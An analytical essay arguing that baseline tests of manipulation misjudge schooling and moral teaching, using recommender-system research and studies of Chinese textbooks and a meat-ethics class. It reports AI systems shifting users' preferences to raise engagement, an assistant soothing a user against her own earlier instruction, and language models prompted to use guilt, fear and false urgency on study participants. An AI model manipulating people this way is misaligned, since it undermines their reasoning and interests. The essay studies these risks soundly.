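# Education, therapy and moral upbringing as counterexamples to baseline definitions of manipulation

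## What is a baseline criterion of manipulation?

A baseline criterion of manipulation classifies an influence as manipulative if the person's resulting values or beliefs differ from a chosen reference, the baseline. The baseline may be what the person valued beforehand, what they would have come to value with nobody steering them, what they would have valued under some other influence, or what they themselves approve of. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) proposed such tests for software that shapes people's tastes, above all the systems that choose the next video or article on a website. But the tests could also apply to teachers, parents, psychotherapists and religious communities that take in willing converts, since they too deliberately change what people value. Most people think these kinds of influence are legitimate when decent people exercise them. It would be hard to accept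 a test that condemned them all, or to use one that failed to catch corrupt versions of them.

A teacher has a fourteen-year-old pupil who finds poetry boring. The teacher reads aloud well, starts with poems about things the pupil already cares about, and takes the pupil's first clumsy opinions seriously. By the summer the pupil reads poetry for pleasure and has given up a video game that used to fill the evenings. The pupil never asked for this change, which is large and which the teacher intended from the first lesson. To decide whether it was manipulation, most people would want to know how the teacher did it, for example whether the teacher lied about the exam or publicly mocked anyone who preferred football. A baseline criterion ignores the method and only compares where the pupil ended up with a reference point. This simplicity attracted engineers.

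### Why engineers wanted a number

A recommender system shows a user a short list of items, records which one the user picks, and then shows another list. Designers increasingly train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries out actions and keeps to those that raise its total reward over time, usually measured by engagement such as clicks. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explained in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences are easier to serve than others, because the site has more material for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than weak ones. A system that maximises engagement over many steps therefore gains by moving users towards the tastes that are easy to serve. The engagement figure does not reveal this shift, and it would be high even if the system had replaced a user's preferences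 entirely, as long as the user kept clicking.

Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a small theorem about this incentive in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the theorem, a person can be in one of two states of mind, and one particular action by the system switches them permanently from the first to the second. Every step is scored by the preferences the person has at that moment. If the average reward the system can earn after the switch is higher, by some margin, than the best average it can earn without ever making the switch, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy (the rule by which the system chooses its next action) makes the switch. The person may dislike being changed, which lowers the system's reward at first, but this loss happens only once and is eventually outweighed by the higher reward at later steps.

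Training the system to look only one step ahead does not solve this problem. Such a system will show users clickbait, because clickbait gets the next click and erodes their trust only afterwards. Carroll and colleagues point out that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

An obvious remedy for manipulation is to penalize the system for changing people, which requires a way to calculate the penalty. Nobody knows how to specify which preferences people ought to have, and most designers would rather not try. With a baseline, designers instead pick a course of change they trust and measure how far the person has ended up from it.

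### Initial preferences, natural shifts and the distance D

The 2022 paper is where the idea took computable form for human preferences. It had a parent in research on side effects, the unintended changes an AI system makes to its surroundings while pursuing a goal, where researchers also have to choose a baseline before they can say what counts as a change. Carroll and colleagues call the trusted course of change a "safe shift". They write a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and the item the user picks as another list $x_t$. The value of the item to the user is the product $x_t^{\top}u_t$, which is large when item and preferences point the same way. The distance between the preferences a policy $\pi$ induces and the safe ones is

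$$D(u^{\pi}_{0:T},\,u^{\text{safe}}_{0:T})=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

To calculate $D$, we score each item the person chose under the system by the preferences the person has now, subtract its score by the preferences the person would have had on the safe course, and add up the differences. Suppose the pupil's new love of poetry is at a right angle to the old tastes, with every list scaled to length one. Each poem chosen for pleasure then scores 1 by the new preferences and 0 by the old ones, so it adds 1 to $D$. Ten such poems give a $D$ of 10.

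The formula leaves the safe course open, and each choice of it yields a different baseline.

The **initial-state baseline** is what the person valued or believed before the influence began, so $u_t^{\text{safe}}=u_0$ at every step. Carroll and colleagues call this a very crude first proposal and add that a system that blindly minimised distance from this baseline would try to keep people's preferences from ever changing.

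The **natural-shift baseline** is the way the person's values would have changed with nobody steering them. People change their minds anyway, and a test should presumably not count those changes against the system. But "natural" change is hard to define. The ideal version in the 2022 paper imagines a user who has access to all the content, can process all of it, and has full control over how their own preferences develop. Since no such user exists to supply data, the working version substitutes a recommender $\pi^{\text{rnd}}$ that offers items at random, so that $u_t^{\text{safe}}=u_t^{\pi^{\text{rnd}}}$. The reasoning is that random lists at least remove the system's own agency.

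To test whether the measure could be used in practice, the researchers simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users at 80 and 270 degrees chose less randomly, which made it possible to get more engagement from them, especially at 270. With a random recommender, users stayed somewhat spread out and drifted mostly towards 80 degrees, the nearer point. A system trained for long-run engagement gathered them around 270 degrees instead. The researchers then trained a second set of systems on a penalised objective, which adds to ordinary engagement the value of the chosen items under users' initial preferences and their value under the natural ones, with equal weight on each. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated users.

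| Value of the chosen items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| by natural-shift preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training had the highest engagement (7.49) but the lowest sum (6.33). With the penalty, its engagement fell to 5.28, but its sum rose to 16.05, the highest. The ranking was the same when the researchers trained the systems on a model of users learned only from logged lists and choices, where the sum was 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it.

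This gap is weaker evidence for the criterion than it looks. The penalised systems were trained on the same three terms that make up the sum, so a high sum shows that the optimisation worked but doesn't show whether the sum tracks manipulation. The researchers themselves judged, from the plotted preferences, that the unpenalised shifts were the bad ones. They also say they chose a setting in which a reward-maximising system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real users may behave differently.

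The table also shows an oddity in $D$. Subtracting the second row from the first gives a distance from initial preferences of 7.57 for the unpenalised long-horizon system and −0.93 for the penalised one. A true distance cannot be negative. Here the minus sign means that users would have valued what they chose slightly more with their old preferences than with their new ones. Their preferences had therefore changed, but $D$ registered no departure. A pupil who has come to love poetry but gets only football reports to read would produce the same result. $D$ measures whether what a person receives suits the preferences they would otherwise have had, which is related to whether their values have changed but is not the same thing.

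A yes-or-no test would also need a cut-off above which a policy counts as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues use $D$ to rank policies and as a penalty in training, neither of which requires a cut-off, and they present a high score as a warning sign. Anyone who uses $D$ as a criterion goes further and treats a high score as defining manipulation.

### Delicate state

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses the same concern by looking at the system's motives. It divides the world into ordinary parts and *delicate* ones, such as a person's political beliefs. A delicate part is both subtle, meaning that designers find it hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A part may be subtle because there is no defensible ranking of its possible states, because designers don't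 trust themselves to write the ranking down, or because the law forbids rewarding one state over another.

Their proposal is to train the system so that it gets no reward through its effects on the delicate part. When the system evaluates an action, the calculation replaces the delicate state that the action would really produce with a stand-in, $\bar z$, which does not depend on the action. They give the example of an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts, with a person blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10, because the long way round gives a reward of only 1. An agent trained on the modified objective computes its rewards as if the person were still on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and walks the long way.

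Farquhar and colleagues list three sources for the stand-in. They write $Z$ for the delicate state, $S$ for the rest, and $n$ for the number of steps ahead.

- A *policy baseline* takes the state that would result if some trusted default policy $\bar\pi$ were in charge: $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the state tends to develop, with no policy named: $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n}\mid z_t,s_t)$.
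- A *fixed baseline* holds the state where it stood: $\bar z = z_t$.

They regard the first as the most principled and the other two as heuristics for cases in which nobody can simulate the default policy.

This method removes a system's reason to influence people but doesn't define manipulation, and the system may still change people as a by-product. The method therefore makes people safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that undirected action is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. The condition did not hold in their simulation of content recommendation, where the modified objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random produced some drift, because the simulated users grew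 fonder of whatever they saw.

The poetry teacher fits this scheme awkwardly, because a pupil's taste is very delicate and the teacher's job is to change it. Cutting the path from the teacher's actions through the pupil's taste to the teacher's success would remove the reason for the lesson.

### Doing nothing and doing something else

The 2024 paper gave the natural-shift idea its cleanest statement. Carroll and colleagues describe a person by a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers whatever affects their evaluations: preferences, beliefs, emotions. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be welcome in one state and unwelcome in another. They then assume an *inaction policy* $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system always does nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is the spread of paths that the person's cognitive state could take under that policy,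 $\mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$, where $\xi^\theta$ stands for the whole path $(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1})$. A policy influences the person exactly when it alters that spread:

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi)\neq\mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Any departure from the natural evolution counts as influence, whatever its size or direction. The paper does not equate influence with manipulation, and it mentions educational assistants and therapy chatbots as systems whose main value may lie in their influence. To turn its definition into a baseline criterion of manipulation, a reader has to add that influence is wrong because it departs from the natural evolution. One objective that Carroll and colleagues examine comes close to including this assumption, since it permits only policies that leave the natural evolution unchanged. In most of their examples, the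 only optimal policy under this objective was to do nothing.

The natural-shift baseline is easy to confuse with the **counterfactual baseline**, which is how the person's values would have changed under a named alternative, such as another teacher or a default policy. In symbols, it is $\mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi')$ for some specified $\pi'$. The two coincide when the named alternative is inaction, and the formal papers tend to switch between them. The random recommender of 2022 was meant to represent the absence of steering, but it is itself a policy that shows people items, and the simulated users had to pick something from every list. Carroll and colleagues computed natural shifts for training by estimating what a given user's preferences would have been under an alternative safe policy. The policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues is explicitly counterfactual, while their state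 baseline is closer to natural drift.

Conflating the two does little damage for software that a designer could choose not to deploy, but it matters a good deal for people. Suppose a teacher gets a pupil to like poetry, and the teacher next door would have done the same. The departure from the baseline is close to zero if the baseline is a year with the other teacher, but it is nearly the whole change if the baseline is a year with no literature lessons. The pupil, the lessons and the outcome are the same in both comparisons, so the verdict depends on which alternative the assessor happened to name.

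### The person's own approval

The **endorsement baseline** uses the person's own approval of the change, rather than distance, as its standard. It has three forms. *Prior endorsement* is approval before the influence. For example, someone tells the bored pupil in September how the year will change them, and the pupil agrees or refuses. *Later endorsement* is approval afterwards, by the person the influence has helped to form. *Idealised endorsement* is the approval the person would give with full information and after careful reflection, conditions that nobody fully meets.

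Prior and later endorsement can conflict. In an example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded her eventual satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging, so the assistant soothes her. She ends up eating badly and feeling content about it, which would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

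Carroll and colleagues do not speak of endorsement, but three of the eight objectives they compare are close relatives. Each scores the whole course of events from one fixed viewpoint: the person's initial reward function $R_{\theta_0}$, their final one $R_{\theta_H}$, or a "privileged" one $R_{\theta^*}$ that the designers take to be correct. Under the last they file coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI system should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. An endorsement test in the same notation could pass an influence $\pi$ when

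$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

with $\theta$ set to $\theta_0$, $\theta_H$ or $\theta^*$. Here $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ the system's action. Written this way, the test still contains the inaction policy on its right-hand side, since approving of a change means preferring it to something. The translation is also imperfect. These reward functions score what happens to a person, and they have no direct way to express a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have.

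### What evaluators measured in 2026

Some recent work on language models defines manipulation by process rather than by a baseline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a large Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), defines it as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion instead uses reasons and evidence that the person can examine. On this view, manipulation always does a harm of process. Whether it also does a harm of outcome depends on whether it succeeds and whether the change is against the person's interests. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans subliminal techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

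The study still uses a baseline, but only to measure how far beliefs and behaviour moved. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India and gave them decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. One group read information cards slanted towards one option. The others talked to a language model that had a hidden instruction to push one option, and for half of these the instruction also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. The cards are a counterfactual baseline in the sense given above, a named alternative influence. Akbulut and colleagues call the result of the comparison with the cards persuasive efficacy, because honest argument may account for part of it. They measured the manipulative process separately by counting eight techniques in the model's messages, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and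 false urgency.

In the public-policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained at least one of the techniques when the instructions called for them, and 8.8% when they did not. Both versions of the model moved people more than the cards did on most of the measures, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. This null result does not prove that the effects were equal, and another language model counted the techniques. Still, a more than threefold difference in how often the model used the techniques had no detectable effect on how far people moved, which is all that a baseline criterion measures.

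Process definitions also have a drawback, because someone has to recognise when reason has been bypassed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, note that monitoring a model's outputs for manipulation is difficult because the word is hard to define. They also expect that measures against manipulation will probably curtail useful educational and emotional applications. The incentive that prompted the search for a baseline now applies to chatbots too, since training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating the people who rate it. A working baseline would be useful because a computer can calculate the distance from a baseline far more easily than it can judge whether a person's reason was bypassed.

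### What a counterexample must show

In a counterexample, the way a baseline criterion classifies some practice conflicts with a judgement about that practice that people have good reason to trust. This conflict can arise in three ways.

A **false positive** is a legitimate influence that the test classifies as manipulation. Under the initial-state baseline, the poetry teacher's influence is a false positive if the teaching was honest and the large change it produced exceeds the cut-off.

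A **false negative** is an illegitimate influence that the test classifies as legitimate. For example, a son might hide his sister's letters so that their elderly father goes on believing she has abandoned him. The father's beliefs and feelings do not change, so the influence passes the test under the initial-state baseline. It fails under the natural-shift baseline, because the father would have read the letters if the son had not interfered. Like a false positive, a false negative counts against a particular baseline, and a different baseline may handle the case correctly.

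A defender of a baseline can easily answer both kinds of error by shifting the cut-off. Raising it means the teacher no longer counts as a manipulator, and lowering it catches a manipulator who works in small steps. A **matched pair**, which is a legitimate and an illegitimate practice that score the same under a given baseline, blocks this reply. Suppose a second teacher produces the same love of poetry in a similar pupil by ridiculing every other taste in front of the class. The two pupils began in the same place, would have drifted the same way without lessons, and now value the same things, so any cut-off that permits the first teacher's method also permits the second's. The argument also works if the legitimate practice departs further from the reference than the illegitimate one. Carroll and colleagues made a similar point in 2024, observing that a formal model built around conspiracy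 theories could also describe a situation in which the influence looks desirable, without any change to the mathematics.

A defender of the baseline criterion can reply in two ways. The first is to accept that the poetry teacher manipulates, even though most people would disagree. How plausible this is depends on how many other practices the criterion would also count as manipulation. The second is to deny that the two cases have the same outcome. A pupil shamed into loving poetry may love it anxiously, or drop it once the class ends, so a finer or later measurement of the pupils' values would distinguish the two cases. Sometimes that will be true, so anyone who offers a matched pair has to show that the people in it came to hold the same values, about as firmly and for about as long.

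## Does schooling fail the natural-shift test?

Children learn to talk without lessons, but few would learn algebra or start reading nineteenth-century novels if nobody taught them. Governments make schooling compulsory because they expect it to change how children turn out. If a school's leavers had the same knowledge, interests and opinions they would have had anyway, parents would conclude that the school had wasted their children's time. Yet that school would get a perfect score on the natural-shift baseline, because it would have caused no departure from how its pupils would have developed without it.

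Few of the people who plan or teach courses would agree with a defender of the baseline who said that schools mainly add knowledge and skills and leave pupils' values roughly where they were. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, quote a 2001 document in which China's Ministry of Education wanted schools to form "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". Philosophy lecturers in the United States have milder ambitions of the same kind. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, write that all three hope their courses will lead students to think and act somewhat differently, and better. Both the ministry and the lecturers want students to change in ways they would not have changed on their own.

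### Scoring a literature course

The distance $D$ compares how well a person's choices suit their present preferences with how well the same choices would have suited the preferences they would otherwise have had. Suppose that a pupil's tastes cover only two subjects, entertainment and literature, so that two numbers describe them. With nobody steering, the pupil would have drifted to (0.9, 0.1), a strong taste for entertainment and almost none for literature. A good literature course brings the pupil to (0.4, 0.9) instead. The pupil then picks a literary work, which we can write as (0, 1). This one step adds to $D$

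$$x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}=(0\times 0.4+1\times 0.9)-(0\times 0.9+1\times 0.1)=0.9-0.1=0.8.$$

If the pupil reads thirty such books and the tastes stay put, $D$ reaches 24.

A pupil who picks a piece of entertainment, (1, 0), adds 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so the total depends on the mixture of choices. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues assumed that users choose an item with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta x^{\top}u}$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably a user picks the favourite. When offered one item of each kind, a pupil with $\beta=1$ picks literature 62% of the time, and the average step adds 0.31. With $\beta=4$, those figures rise to 88% and 0.65. The simulated users had these two values of $\beta$ at the two points where they were easiest to engage. A teacher who gives pupils new tastes and also helps them choose by those tastes therefore gets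 a worse score than one who gives them the tastes but leaves them choosing less reliably.

If party pamphlets replace literature in the example, a propaganda course moves a similar pupil from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.9), where the second number now stands for a taste for pamphlets. Every pamphlet the pupil picks up adds 0.8. The arithmetic does not depend on what the second number stands for or how the instructors raised it.

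A third school is in a town where most families despise a minority that lives across the river. Its pupils would have grown up with this prejudice anyway, and the teachers never mention it. The pupils' preferences are therefore the ones they would have drifted to, $u_t^{\pi}=u_t^{\text{safe}}$, so $D$ is 0 whatever they choose. That score is defensible for the silent school, because silence is arguably not influence and so not manipulation. But a neighbouring school whose teachers patiently talk their pupils out of the prejudice will have a positive score as soon as the pupils act on their new attitudes, so by this measure it is more suspect than the silent school.

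### New textbooks in China

These examples use invented numbers, but real courses have changed students' values on purpose, and researchers have measured the changes. Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government introduced new high school textbooks, including ones for politics, province by province. It wanted the politics course to shape students' beliefs, and a 2004 memo from the State Council, the country's highest administrative body, set out how. The word "election" appeared 2 times in the old politics books and 120 times in the new ones, and "democracy" went from 11 appearances to 282. The new books also taught that political participation without the leadership of the Communist Party inevitably becomes disorderly, and that markets left alone produce instability and inequality.

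The timing made a natural experiment possible. A student who started high school in the year of the change used the new books for all three years, while a student one year older in the same province used the old ones throughout. In 2013 Cantoni and colleagues surveyed 1,954 undergraduates at Peking University, of whom 1,335 had studied the new books and 619 the old. They estimated the effect with the equation

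$$y_{icp}=\gamma_c+\delta_p+\beta N_{cp}+\varepsilon_{icp}.$$

Here $y_{icp}$ is an attitude of student $i$, who started high school in year $c$ in province $p$. $\gamma_c$ accounts for nationwide differences between year groups, $\delta_p$ accounts for lasting differences between provinces, and $\varepsilon_{icp}$ is individual variation. $N_{cp}$ is 1 for students with the new books and 0 for the rest, so $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the choice rule) is the effect of the new books.

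The term $\gamma_c$ works much like a natural-shift baseline, since it estimates how attitudes would have moved from one year group to the next without the reform. But students with the old books were also learning politics from the government, so $\beta$ measures a departure from a counterfactual baseline, the previous textbook. Education researchers can rarely find a better baseline, because almost every comparison group has had schooling too. The closest case that Cantoni and colleagues mention is a 2011 study by Friedman and colleagues, who used experimental differences in Kenyan women's access to extra schooling. The study found that schooling affected attitudes but could not identify which lessons were responsible.

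The new textbooks moved attitudes towards government, political institutions and the economy by about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. The largest shift was 0.247 standard deviations, in a combined index of trust in government officials. Trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations and people in general did not move, so the students had not become more trusting across the board. They also rated China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The government failed to produce a statistically reliable change in national or ethnic identity, and support for protecting the environment moved, if anything, in the opposite direction to the one it wanted. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks and bonds, but their political activity was not significantly different.

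Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates answered the survey. In a paper follow-up with 347 students who had not taken part the first time, the effects went in the same direction for 8 of the 12 groups of questions. A more serious concern is that students may have repeated what the new books had taught them to say. But the researchers asked for opinions in a form unlike exam questions, and the answers covered the whole scale, with 65% of students rating their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5. Students who used the old and new books also described their teachers' methods similarly, which suggests that the books' content caused the effects.

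In their conclusion, Cantoni and colleagues take this result as evidence that an authoritarian state can effectively indoctrinate students. They also see a "brighter side", because the result supports scholars such as John Dewey, who thought that schools could teach the civic values on which a democracy depends. Both readings rest on the same estimate of $\beta$. To choose between them, a reader has to know who selected the content and for whose benefit, which the regression was not designed to measure.

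### A lesson on eating meat

The other half of the comparison comes from the University of California, Riverside. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a study of four large introductory philosophy classes in 2017. For one week, some discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the others studied the ethics of giving to charity. The meat groups read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed it with a teaching assistant for fifty minutes and could also watch an eleven-minute film advocating vegetarianism. The charity groups, which served as the control, had a similar week on their topic. After exclusions, the study included 1,143 students.

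About a week later, 1,032 of them answered an anonymous questionnaire. In the meat groups, 43% agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a threshold meant to exclude most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. Before the study, Cokelet and Singer had expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change.

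One of the study's tests showed no difference between the groups. The researchers had also sent every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes, and 10% of those who used it in each group chose something without meat. Only a third of the students redeemed the voucher, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Students who agreed more strongly that factory-farmed meat is unethical bought less meat, but the correlation was weak (−0.13). According to the receipts, many students cut down a little, and only one seemed to have become a vegetarian after the lesson.

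### How far the two effects can be compared

Both studies report effects in standard deviations, and by that measure the ethics lesson (0.35) moved people further than the textbooks did (at most 0.247 among the combined indices). The pattern is similar for the *persuasion rate*, the percentage of people without a given view whom a message brings to hold it. Cantoni and colleagues found a median rate of 8% across all their questions, and a rate above 20% for more than a quarter of them. A similar calculation gives about 20% for the ethics lesson, because 71% of the charity groups did not call factory-farmed meat unethical and the lesson raised agreement by 14 points.

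On these measures, if a cut-off is strict enough for the textbooks to fail the test, the ethics lesson fails too. But the figures don't show that an hour of philosophy changes people more than three years of state textbooks, because the studies measured different things. The philosophers asked about the exact topic of the lesson roughly a week after it, while the economists asked about general attitudes, in some cases nearly four years after students had left school. The size of a standard deviation also differs between the studies, because it depends on how much the respondents disagreed with one another to begin with. And for questions with more than two answers, Cantoni and colleagues counted anyone at or above the median answer as holding the view.

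A defender of the baseline could answer that the effects differ in how long they lasted. The textbook effect was still there years later, whereas Schwitzgebel and colleagues followed most of their students for only several weeks and some for several months. They saw no decline, though they had little data with which to detect one. Their 2021 paper describes a comparable lesson that did wear off, in an experiment by Jalil and colleagues at Occidental College. There, 215 economics students heard about either the climate and health effects of eating meat or economic inequality. Meat purchases in the first group fell from about 58% to 54% and were back near their old level by the end of the academic year. So the two cases are not a strict matched pair, which would need the same values, held as firmly and for as long. But duration would be an odd basis for the verdict, since teachers hope that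 what they teach will last, and propaganda is no more acceptable when its effects fade quickly.

The ethics study itself contains a closer match. Results varied widely between the teaching assistants who led the meat groups. Of one assistant's students, 27% agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical, about the same as in the control groups, compared with 59% of another's. Some of this spread will be chance. But suppose that two assistants had both reached 59%, one by answering objections well and the other by making meat-eaters feel ashamed to speak. Their students would have had the same lesson plan, the same article and the same resulting opinions. The researchers did not systematically record how the assistants taught, and $D$ does not depend on that information.

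Some readers may doubt whether the ethics lesson is a clear example of legitimate influence. All the assistants who taught the meat groups were vegetarians, and some told their students so. The assigned reading argued for only one side, although the assistants presented both sides in discussion. Of the students who watched the whole film, 54% called factory-farmed meat unethical, against 38% of those who skipped it, though students who already sympathised may have been more likely to watch. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that the lesson could have worked through rational argument, emotion or social influence, and that they cannot tell which mattered. These doubts are reasonable, and they show that people judge a lesson partly by how it changes students' minds. Someone who learned that students had merely copied a popular assistant would think less of the lesson, even though the receipts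 and questionnaire answers would be the same.

### The measure as a warning flag

Carroll and colleagues (2022) treat a high $D$ only as a reason to investigate a policy further. They acknowledge that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so their approach will penalise some safe policies. On this view, the literature course's high $D$ is a false alarm of a kind they predicted, and a human reviewer can dismiss it.

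For a recommender system, this is a sensible tradeoff. A user loses little if the software doesn't lead them to a new hobby, and a company can investigate the few policies that stand out. In schools, however, any course that succeeds in changing what its pupils care about will be flagged. An inspector who used $D$ to decide which schools to visit would visit all the effective ones, and $D$ wouldn't help the inspector tell which of them were indoctrinating their pupils. The inspector would also stay away from the town with the inherited prejudice, where the score is 0. Carroll and colleagues summarize their philosophy as the idea that "things shouldn't go too bad" close to the safe changes, but that is only true where the natural course of events is tolerable.

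False alarms do more damage when designers build the measure into training, because no reviewer then looks at each case. The penalised objective from 2022 adds up an item's value under current, initial and natural-shift preferences. Suppose the pupil started the year with preferences of 0.9 for entertainment and 0.1 for literature, and would have kept them without the literature course. After the course, a literary work is worth 0.9 under current preferences and 0.1 under each of the other two, for a total of 1.1. If the system instead leaves the pupil's tastes alone and supplies entertainment, each item is worth 0.9 under all three, for a total of 2.7. On engagement alone, the two policies would have tied at 0.9. With the penalty, a system that could teach literature, such as an AI tutor, scores higher by not teaching it.

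Someone could defend the reply by adding schooling to the trusted changes. The framework allows this, since the safe shift can be a family of possible paths. But each path is only a sequence of preferences over time. If the family includes the path that pupils follow with a good literature teacher, it also includes the identical path that they follow with a teacher who uses ridicule. A designer who wants to admit only the good teacher has to look at something besides the path.

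### Education and the ideal natural shift

Carroll and colleagues could also argue, more ambitiously, that good schooling may bring a person closer to the ideal of natural change than drift would. They used the random recommender only as a stand-in for that ideal, which is a user with access to all content and full control over their own preferences. No fourteen-year-old is like this user. Most novels are not really accessible to a pupil who cannot follow a long sentence, and nobody can decide to read a poet they have never heard of. Teachers remove some of these obstacles.

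If so, the verdict on the literature course can change. Suppose a pupil with all of those powers would have ended up at (0.5, 0.8). When the taught pupil, at (0.4, 0.9), picks a literary work, the step now adds only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. When an untaught pupil, at (0.9, 0.1), picks entertainment, the step adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Leaving the pupil alone is therefore the larger departure from the ideal. The town with the inherited prejudice might also now get a positive score, if knowing more about the people across the river would have ended the prejudice.

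This version of the baseline seems better, but nobody can observe it, and using the random recommender as a substitute removes its advantage. The equivalent for a school would be to hand pupils books at random, including books they cannot yet read, and treat the resulting tastes as the safe ones.

Without data, someone has to judge where a fully informed pupil would end up, and people will judge by what they already value. A literature teacher may be sure that anyone who could read everything would come to love George Eliot, while a games designer may be just as sure that this reader would go back to games. The officials behind the Chinese textbooks could claim that a citizen with complete information would trust the government more, and therefore that their course doesn't depart from the ideal baseline. They might well be wrong, but showing that would take an argument about Chinese politics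 rather than a measurement of students. Designers turned to baselines to avoid ranking people's preferences themselves, but with the ideal baseline they still do so indirectly.

The ideal also leaves it unclear how a person would use full control over their own tastes. A pupil who likes games might use it to keep liking them, while another might want to become someone who reads. Both would be controlling their own development, so the baseline would depend on wishes the pupils already had, some of which came from their parents and schools.

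### Exempting true beliefs

A simpler amendment would keep natural drift as the baseline but ignore any change that brings a person closer to the truth. Nobody thinks a geography teacher manipulates pupils by teaching them where the Danube flows, even if they were unlikely to find out on their own. The exemption removes many false positives, including most teaching of mathematics and natural science.

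Part of the Chinese reform would pass as well. The new textbooks covered elections much more, and students who used them were more likely to believe, correctly, that China holds elections for village heads and for representatives in the People's Congress. But Cantoni and colleagues point out that the added facts may also have changed students' attitudes. A textbook author can mislead students with accurate statements by choosing which ones to include. A student who learns about village elections, but hears less about what those elections cannot decide, may conclude that the country is more democratic than it is.

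In the ethics lesson, much of what students learned about factory farms was true, and some of them bought less meat as a result. If the exemption covers only the beliefs, the change in what students are willing to eat still counts as a departure, and the lesson remains a false positive. If it also covers changes in values that true beliefs bring about, the lesson passes, but so does a propagandist who prints only selected facts. The truth of a belief also doesn't show how a person acquired it, since a teacher can beat a child into learning the multiplication table.

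The exemption hardly applies to literature, because a taste for poetry isn't true or false in the way that a belief about the Danube is. The same seems to hold for many civic values that schools teach, such as loyalty to one's country or tolerance of neighbours one dislikes. Some philosophers believe that there are truths about value, and they could extend the exemption to lessons that bring pupils closer to those truths.

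But someone must decide what the moral truth is before applying the test. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the ethics of meat partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that the typical North American ought to eat less factory-farmed meat, and the researchers expected good reasoning to move students in that direction. Expert agreement is some evidence of moral truth, but experts do not agree in this way about patriotism or the proper limits of the market. The Chinese ministry already claims the exemption for its own lessons when it refers to "a correct value system". A liberal education minister who disagreed would have to argue that the values were incorrect, and the distance from natural drift would no longer matter to either ministry.

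### How philosophers define indoctrination

Philosophers of education have worked on the same problem since the 1960s without using baselines. They ask what distinguishes education from indoctrination, which is, roughly, teaching that leaves people closed to reasons against the beliefs or values they have learned. The exact definition is disputed, but most proposals define indoctrination by the content of the teaching, the teacher's aim, the method or the outcome.

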